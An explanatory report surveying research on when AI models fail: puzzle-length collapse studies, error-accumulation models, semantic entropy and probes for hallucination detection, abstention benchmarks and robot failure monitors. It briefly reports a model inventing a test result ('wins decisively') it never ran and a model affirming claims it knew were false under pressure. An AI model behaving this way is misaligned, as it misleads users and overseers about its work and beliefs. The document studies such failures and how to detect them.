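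| SSB-hard, classes similar to familiar ones | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best detector separately for each collection after seeing the results. DINOv3-7B, a network with about 20 times as many weights, still accepted 64.4% of the images in the last collection.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is a deliberately difficult set of 655 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ImageNet's creators had mistakenly put in one of them, such as a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. In 358 of the photographs, the object is closely related to the class on the label, such as a different breed or a related species. Many errors on these images would be mild, but confusing two similar mushrooms could be fatal, and the benchmark counts both kinds of error equally.

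Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written names. They gave each model a list of unfamiliar names besides the 1,000 familiar ones, and rejected any image that matched an unfamiliar name better. A language model produced about 19,600 unfamiliar names by listing close relatives of every familiar class. With this list, the best model wrongly accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar images. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted only 6.0%. The model's features could therefore separate most of the images, but the detector needed the correct names to do so. An engineer who knew those names in advance could have added them to the list of classes instead.

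## Experiments with harder and harder problems for language models

Researchers can also test a language model by making a problem longer while keeping its rules fixed. Measuring the length at which accuracy falls, and how quickly it falls, directly tests whether failure is sudden.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on harder and harder versions of four puzzles. Reasoning models write out long "thinking" text before they answer.

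| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river without leaving an actor among rival agents unprotected | 11 moves for three pairs |
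| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with n |

The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without thinking. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which takes 255. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, typically going wrong by the fourth of the 11 moves required.

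The reasoning models wrote more thinking text as the puzzles grew, then less as accuracy approached zero, although most were far from their output limit. In principle, a monitor could use this drop as a warning signal. But thinking is also short on easy puzzles, so the monitor would need a measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

### Objections and reruns

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to the design of these experiments. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). The scoring also counted a model as failing if it understood the pattern but chose not to write out every move. Most seriously, the experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.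 When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the main drop comes much earlier. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen concedes that the drop comes well before the output limit and suggests that models stop before they have to. Stopping early would explain incomplete lists of legal moves, but not illegal moves.

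Random token sampling doesn't explain the drop either. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with randomness turned off, even though it solved 18% of those puzzles with randomness on.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time so that no single answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three, because few sequences of moves are safe in those puzzles. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original River Crossing results don't show a general limit on solution length.

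The drop in token use also depended on the set-up. Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the Tower of Hanoi became too hard, but two copies of the model working on it together kept using many tokens while moving disks back and forth.

These objections don't explain the failure on Tower of Hanoi, but it is less clear what that failure shows about reasoning. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treats the results as damning, yet concedes that many people also fail with eight disks. The models could write a correct program, so they had some grasp of the method but failed to carry it out. Consistent with this, Shojaee and colleagues found that including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. This finding is more informative for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, where they supplied a trial-and-error search that left the model to find the right moves.

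### The same pattern in nine puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), extends the test to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and measuring water with two jugs. The researchers gave six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. When a solution was a series of moves, a program checked each move.

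Average success was high at the first level and fell most steeply between the third and fourth. On the water-jug puzzle, all six models succeeded up to level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at level 4, and none did at level 5. Most models failed even the easiest level of Sudoku. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%.

The study describes some wrong answers as "confident", in the sense that the text is fluent but the solution is invalid. It did not measure the models' confidence, so it is evidence of steep drops in accuracy but not of confident failure.

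Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually as problems get harder, while an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. However, they define the point of collapse as the steepest part of the curve, and a gradual decline can have a steepest part too. The difficulty levels are also not equal steps, since adding one disk to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves.

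### What a constant error rate predicts

A steep drop can occur even if nothing about the model changes. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and a single error ruins the attempt. It gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all n steps right with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

If p is 99%, the model succeeds 90% of the time on 10 steps, 37% on 100 and 0.7% on 500. The table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

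| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Plotted against the number of disks, the values in the 99% column seem to collapse between six and nine, but they decline smoothly when plotted against the number of moves. With all-or-nothing scoring, even a small error rate makes failure nearly certain over enough moves. The fall looks steeper when plotted by disks because each added disk doubles the work.

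Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability on long tasks. The formula assumes that the model never corrects an error, so a model that checks its work can do better.

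### Evidence that the model changes too

A constant error rate per step also limits how steeply success can fall. For success to drop from 95% to 5%, the task must become about 58 times as long, whatever the error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, that takes about six more disks. If success falls faster than this, accuracy per step is lower in the larger puzzles.

By this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate did change. Its success rate fell from nearly perfect at five disks to nearly zero at eight. A constant error rate would predict 66% success at eight disks if "nearly perfect" means 95%, and 42% if it means 90%.

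With 12 disks, the model also sometimes made its first error before move 50, although it got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks. The shortest solution for 12 disks starts with the same 1,023 moves that solve 10, so the model had trouble with moves it could make correctly in a smaller puzzle.

Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy per step directly. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, they named one word and asked the model to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. To judge each turn separately, they checked whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

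All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without thinking, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models with thinking off, but did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking on.

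The researchers call this self-conditioning: a model's past errors make new ones more likely. It can't explain the first error in a run, because the history contains no errors until then. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run fails at its first error, so only the harm from length can steepen the fall. Self-conditioning matters more for an agent that keeps working after a mistake, since one unnoticed error may lead to others.

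Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a smooth curve in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up inside the model as it processes more tokens, and that the output goes wrong only once they pass a threshold. In a simple case of their formula,

P(success) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r reflects the model's level of internal noise. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% success at 100 steps.

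| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The success rate stays high for longer than it would with a constant error rate, then falls faster. It drops from 90% to 10% when tasks become about 4.7 times as long, compared with 22 times for a constant error rate. An engineer who tested only short tasks would see no hint of this drop.

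Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was to write out the first moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, using a simple rule to find each move. Accuracy fell along the predicted curve, while the assumption of constant, independent errors fitted the data poorly. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the failures come from accumulated noise rather than a collapse of reasoning.

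A good fit doesn't prove that explanation, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fit once they made the model follow a single method.

### A few hard steps

The most abrupt changes come from a few individual moves that the model usually gets wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for a puzzle and asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position, so a long history could not affect the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few.

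One remedy is to sample each move repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes. Pushkin and Abbé compared this with a lookahead method, which accepts a move if the first samples all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the method takes a vote on what those predictions imply. The table shows GPT-5.2's success rates in Checker Jumping.

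| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting, success fell from 100% to zero when the researchers added one checker of each colour, then rose to 96% when they added another. The puzzle's length can't explain the drop, because success recovered when the puzzle got longer still. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but if the model usually makes the same mistake on a move, voting makes that mistake almost certain, and one such move is enough to make every attempt fail. Which moves were hard also depended on the model, not just on the puzzle.

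Disagreement between samples can still warn of a mistake on these moves, even though the majority is wrong. If a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the chance that 15 samples all agree on it is about 0.05%, so the system would almost always detect disagreement and look ahead. If the model made the mistake 99% of the time, all 15 would agree 86% of the time, and there would usually be no warning.

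The suddenness therefore comes partly from how success is measured and partly from the model itself. Strict scoring and doubling task lengths would produce a steep fall in success even at a constant error rate. But accuracy per step also drops in longer tasks, and a few hard steps can cause a true jump in failures. Engineers can still measure success at several lengths and forecast the failure rate at nearby ones, though a forecast from short tasks alone is likely to be too optimistic.

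### How far the thresholds have moved

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers reasoning models could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If each model's error rate were constant, these lengths would correspond to about one error in 540, 1,940 and 9,750 steps. Gemini's accuracy per step would then be 99.8% and GPT-5's 99.99%, a small difference that lets GPT-5 add 18 times as many numbers. Numbers can be added in any order, however, so the results may not carry over to tasks where each step depends on the last.

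The thresholds in the original puzzles have risen as well. In the Apple experiments, Checker Jumping became too hard at around four checkers of each colour, or 24 moves. GPT-5.2 succeeded 80% of the time with 17 of each, or 323 moves, even at a low setting for reasoning effort. This is a large advance, but the prompt included the best strategy and software checked for disagreement, so the gain doesn't come from the model alone.

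Progress on hard mathematics has been even faster. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems, was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The puzzle results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what current models can solve. There seem to be no published results on the original puzzles for the models released in autumn 2026, and FrontierMath doesn't vary the length of a problem while keeping its rules the same. It is still unknown how steeply the newest models' accuracy falls on longer tasks, and at what length.

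## Tests of whether language models know when they are wrong

A language model's wrong answer to a long or obscure problem does less harm if some signal marks it as doubtful. The signal can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, a confidence level that the model outputs, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, or its activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text).

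### From words to meanings

A signal based on a model's token probabilities needs almost no extra computation, but the length and wording of an answer can distort it. If each of the 20 tokens in an answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only 36%, so it looks less reliable than a one-word answer with a probability of 60%. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but not for wording. For example, a model might divide its probability among "Lyon", "She was born in Lyon" and "Lyon, in France", which gives each version a low probability even though all three name the same city.

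The makers of commercial models often don't reveal token probabilities. As a substitute, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running the finished answer through a second model with public weights and measuring that model's uncertainty. The two models may differ in knowledge or style, so the second model's uncertainty can be a biased estimate of the first's.

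When a model is asked for its confidence, it generates the number as text, like any other answer, and pressure can change what a model states. The MASK test measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a user or a developer's instructions push it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports that the model did so more often than other recent Claude models. In its reasoning text, the model recognised that claims such as a faked moon landing were false, but it went along with them, partly because it judged the request to be low-harm. MASK tests claims rather than confidence, but pressure could presumably change a stated confidence in the same way.

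Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by measuring disagreement about meaning. Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in papers from 2023 and 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times, with randomness on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
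3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the K answers as its probability.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a certain painter was born.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | "Lyon"; "In Lyon"; "Lyon, France"; "She was born in Lyon"; "Her birthplace was Lyon" | 0.5 |
| Marseille | "Marseille"; "In Marseille"; "She was born in Marseille" | 0.3 |
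| Nice | "Nice"; "The city of Nice" | 0.2 |

The three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the semantic entropy is 1.03. The maximum for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30, reached when every answer has a different meaning. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.45. Entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 2.30, because no two answers are worded the same. If all ten answers had named Lyon in different words, it would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

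Long answers contain many claims, and a model may be sure of some and not others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately. It samples 25 new answers to the same prompt, and a second model judges whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy of these judgments, which is 0.95 if 15 answers support the claim, five contradict it and five do neither. An entropy of zero doesn't show that the answers support the claim, because it is also zero if all 25 contradict it.

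### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose the painter was born in Grenoble, but the model answers "Lyon" all ten times. The semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if Lyon were correct, so there is no warning. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because semantic entropy depends only on how the model distributes probability among its own answers. If the model answered "Lyon" 95% of the time, ten samples would all agree in 60% of trials, and 25 samples would all agree in only 28%, so the larger sample would reveal disagreement more often. But it would do so just as often for a correct answer that the model gave 95% of the time.

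*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies self-consistent errors, in which a language model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Larger models make far fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but their self-consistent errors are about as common as in smaller models, or more common. All four types of detection method in the study had significant trouble identifying self-consistent errors.

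Improving a model can make its remaining errors harder to detect by sampling, which checks whether the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, with answers that vary on 30 of them and stay the same on 10. A larger model gets only 20 wrong, with 10 of each kind. A sampling method that caught every varying error would miss a quarter of the small model's errors but half of the larger model's.

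The same study found that different models often repeat different errors, so its detector combines evidence from the activations of the original model and a second one. This significantly improved the detection of self-consistent errors in three families of models. In the example, the second model might associate the painter with Grenoble. The difference in errors also makes the substitute for token probabilities more appealing, because the second model's uncertainty can provide separate evidence about whether the answer is right, even though it may be a poor estimate of the first model's uncertainty. Neither method would help if both models had learned the wrong birthplace from the same web page.

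*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as a signal for confabulations, the hallucinations in which a model makes something up. According to the paper, it is among the best methods for detecting them, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them by meaning takes more. The paper proposes a Bayesian method that estimates the entropy with less computation.

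### Reading the activations

Another way to avoid repeated sampling is to use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. To train one, engineers sample several answers to each of many questions, calculate the semantic entropy of each set of answers, and fit the weights so that the probe predicts it from the activations of a single run. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the finished probe adds very little computation. The study found that probes could predict semantic entropy from activations in a variety of models and tasks.

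A probe of this kind also has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If its training set included the painter question with ten wrong answers of "Lyon", the probe would learn to treat the model's state as a sign of low uncertainty. Engineers could instead train a probe on whether answers were right or wrong, but they would need the correct answers, and the probe might not work on new kinds of question, just as the warning network for CLIP lost most of its advantage on new kinds of image.

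Activations can also show that a model made something up even when its text sounds certain. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. The tool's description of the activations at the words "wins decisively" included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

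This is one example from transcripts that were mostly already suspicious, so it doesn't show how often the tool would catch an invented result or raise a false alarm. An invented result also differs from a mistaken belief, because the conversation contained evidence that no test had taken place, while a model that had learned the wrong birthplace might have nothing in its activations to suggest an error.

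### Unclear questions

Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. A model asked "Who won the race?" might be able to name the winner of every race the user could mean. Asking which race the user meant would be more useful than abstaining.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate this source of uncertainty from the others:

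total entropy = specification + epistemic + residual

The method estimates three parts of the uncertainty by generating clarified versions of the question and comparing the answers of several models. The specification part measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another, and the epistemic part measures how much the answers differ between models. The residual is the uncertainty that remains within each model once the question is clear.

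Suppose a single model is asked a question with two equally likely meanings, each with one certain answer. The total entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is specification uncertainty. If the question has only one meaning but the model gives two answers equally often, the total is the same, but all of it is residual uncertainty. Ordinary semantic entropy can't distinguish the two cases.

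The researchers tested whether the specification part could detect unclear questions. One test used 1,000 questions, each in an intact version and a damaged version that no longer made clear what was being asked. The other used 1,971 separate questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. The table gives the AUROC for two small models from Google's Gemma family and a mixture of different models.

| Models | Damaged questions, specification | Damaged questions, ordinary entropy | Ambiguous questions, specification | Ambiguous questions, ordinary entropy |
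|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Gemma E4B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The new measure was only slightly better than ordinary semantic entropy on damaged questions. Ordinary entropy was no better than guessing on ambiguous questions, perhaps because the models tended to answer according to just one meaning. The specification part did better on these, but still ranked about a third or more of the pairs wrongly. The residual part was the most informative of the three for detecting wrong answers to familiar kinds of question. A system that can both ask for clarification and decline to answer may therefore need a separate signal for each.

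### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers can make an input unfamiliar to an image classifier by leaving its class out of the training data. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial language model, and they usually can't find out what it was trained on. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data for Mythos 5.1 only as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

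Whether a question is out-of-distribution depends on whether the definition concerns the question's form or the fact it asks for. Even a complete list of the training data would not be enough to decide. For example, a question about an obscure person's birthday looks like thousands of others, but the date may appear nowhere in the training data. If someone writes a question about the capital of France backwards, it looks strange even though the answer appears in the data many times.

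Testers choose questions by properties they can check. They can ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends, lengthen a problem without changing its rules, keep the questions secret, or write questions that have no answer. These tests establish what a good response would be, though not that the input is unfamiliar to the model.

A model may have memorised a published test, so it matters whether the questions are kept secret. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models that had memorised the public questions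 should have scored higher on them. However, the private questions may still cover facts familiar to the models, because the benchmark draws on established academic and industry sources.

### Questions that a model should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models abstain from answering when they should. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgement or rely on outdated information. Others leave out necessary information, as someone would by asking for the right dose of a drug without giving the patient's weight.

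The researchers tested 20 leading models and concluded that abstention was an unsolved problem. Larger models were hardly better at it. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly train reasoning models on.

One likely cause is that the problems used in such training almost always have a correct answer, so a model rarely gains anything by objecting to the problem. Ordinary tests also reward guessing, which would add to this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. This supports the idea that the difficulty lies partly in the models' behaviour. If so, better training could help even without a better measure of uncertainty.

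Reasoning before answering can also improve a model's confidence signal, although the training that teaches a model to reason makes it less likely to abstain. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence became informative about its errors only after it had solved the problem.

The *AbstentionBench* results are from 2025, so they do not show how the models of late 2026 behave. A newer test would also need answerable questions, since a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones.

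### Current models on factual questions

In the AA-Omniscience benchmark, models answer questions from memory, without a web search, and may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that never answers scores zero. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

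Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the change in scores.

Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't get right. For Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, the rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

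Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate in an earlier version of the test was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The measure is easy to misread, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. One of the lowest rates on the current list, 8%, is for LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion weights. The rate also differs from the chance that an answer is wrong. Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, but of the questions it answers either rightly or wrongly, it gets about 13% wrong.

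The results also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers, a setting developers call effort. Gemini 4 Carbon achieved its 4% at medium effort. Raising Fable 5.2's effort from high to maximum increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

Developers can make a model look better by choosing the most favourable setting for each score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the model's system card did not always properly explain the tests. For example, a model might get 80% of questions right and 15% wrong at high effort, and 60% right and 5% wrong at low effort. Its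 developer could then report 80% right and 5% wrong, although the model does not achieve both at either setting.

### Confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions on many subjects. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in early 2025, found that the best model got 8% right on the full set, and that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Accuracy has since risen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These models could use tools, which makes the comparison with 2025 less direct.

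Anthropic's comparison gives accuracy but not calibration. Higher accuracy alone would reduce overconfidence, even if the models were no better at identifying their errors. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would be overconfident by 82 percentage points at 8% accuracy, but by only about 16 points at 74.2%. A low calibration error on this test today would therefore be weak evidence that a model can identify its wrong answers.

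Open-ended research may have no answer key against which to check a model's confidence. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, to plan difficult biological projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". "Calibrated" is used more loosely here than when it means that probabilities match frequencies. The model overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work, which could mislead a researcher even if all its facts were correct.

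### When an error has a stated cost

A more demanding test is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and check whether it changes which questions it answers. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when a wrong answer loses one point, and above 90% when it loses nine.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 70% chance on each of 20 and a 20% chance on each of the other 20. The table shows the average results if the model estimates these chances correctly and answers only when answering raises its expected score.

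| Points lost per error | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score | Score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 71 | 9 | 20 | 62 | 50 |
| 9 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 30 | −150 |

As the penalty for wrong answers rises, the model should first withhold the answers least likely to be right. A model that abstained more often, but not on the questions it was likely to get wrong, would lose many correct answers and still make penalized errors.

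The comparison of instructions by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, gives some evidence on whether a model knows when it is wrong. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If it did as well on the first group as before, it got only about 9% of the additional answers right. The model had therefore mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. The experiment covered only one change of instruction, though, and didn't test whether the model would respond correctly to penalties of different sizes.

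Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. On the public questions of AA-Omniscience, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Suppose a new model gives five more right answers and five more wrong ones per 100 questions than an old one. The two models tie if the penalty is one point per error, but the new model scores 40 points lower if the penalty is nine.

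## Tests of warnings given during a task

A robot acts at every step of a task, and so does a software agent that edits files or changes bookings. For these systems, a warning is useful only if it leaves time to stop.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into the robot's next few movements. A monitor computes a warning score each time the network runs. It often averages the last few scores to smooth out brief jumps, and it raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold.

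Engineers usually set the threshold using successful runs, because failures can be dangerous to collect. They have to account for run length, since a longer run has more chances to cross the threshold. If each step of a successful run had an independent 1% chance of crossing it, 63% of successful 100-step runs would cause a false alarm. One solution is to set the threshold using only the highest score from each run. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, took the highest scores from 50 successful runs and used the second-highest of these as the threshold. By the rank argument behind conformal prediction, at most 5% of new successful runs should cause an alarm if conditions stay the same.

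The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the alarm goes off, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing scores 0.5. Detection time is how far into the run the first alarm comes, averaged over the detected failures. Lead time also depends on when the harm occurs. If a robot drops a cup at step 40 of 100 and the alarm comes at step 50, the detection time is 50%, but the alarm comes ten steps after the harm.

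### Changing the weights of a robot's network

Lee and Har made four copies of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and added small random changes to some of the weights in each. The original and the copies receive the same images and instruction, and the warning score is the variance of the movements they predict. Only the original controls the robot. The method resembles an ensemble but doesn't require training several networks.

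A simpler method is to sample several predictions from the unchanged network, which starts each one from random noise. But these samples may differ only because the task has several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Lee and Har therefore gave all the copies the same noise, so that only the weights varied.

The method was tested on LIBERO-PRO, an existing benchmark of simulated tasks that differ from the robot's training tasks in the objects' positions or appearance, or in the surroundings. The test used 12 suites of 500 runs each.

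| Signal | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Detection time (% of run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | 0.866 | 0.760 | 55.65 |
| Repeated sampling, variance | 0.814 | 0.712 | 49.34 |
| Repeated sampling, entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 | 56.81 |
| Unfamiliarity of the network's features | 0.736 | 0.630 | 67.50 |

Changing the weights gave a higher AUROC than the variance of repeated samples on all 12 suites. But the entropy of repeated samples did better than changing the weights on six of them, so how variation is measured also matters.

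The largest improvement over sampling variance came in a suite with shifted object positions, where the robot succeeded only 21% of the time. The AUROC was 0.640 with changed weights, while sampling scored 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. A robot that always reaches for where an object used to be would produce consistent samples, which may be why sampling failed. The new method still ranked more than a third of the pairs of failed and successful runs in the wrong order.

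Sampling raised its alarms earlier, at 49.34% of the run on average compared with 55.65% for changed weights. In a run of 200 steps, the difference is about 13 steps. The two averages cover different suites because Lee and Har left out those where a method detected too few failures or raised too many false alarms. This removed two suites for sampling and none for changed weights. On the ten suites included for both methods, the averages are 49.3% and 56.8%, a slightly larger gap.

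An operator can usually get earlier alarms from any monitor by lowering its threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. A monitor's average alarm time can also be later because it catches more failures. If one monitor catches 50 failures, all at 30% of the run, and another catches the same 50 at the same point plus 40 more at 70%, the second monitor's average is 48%, although it is no later on the failures both catch. Sampling's earlier alarms are therefore an advantage only if it catches the failures that matter and the operator can tolerate its false alarms.

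### Why unfamiliar scenes often end well

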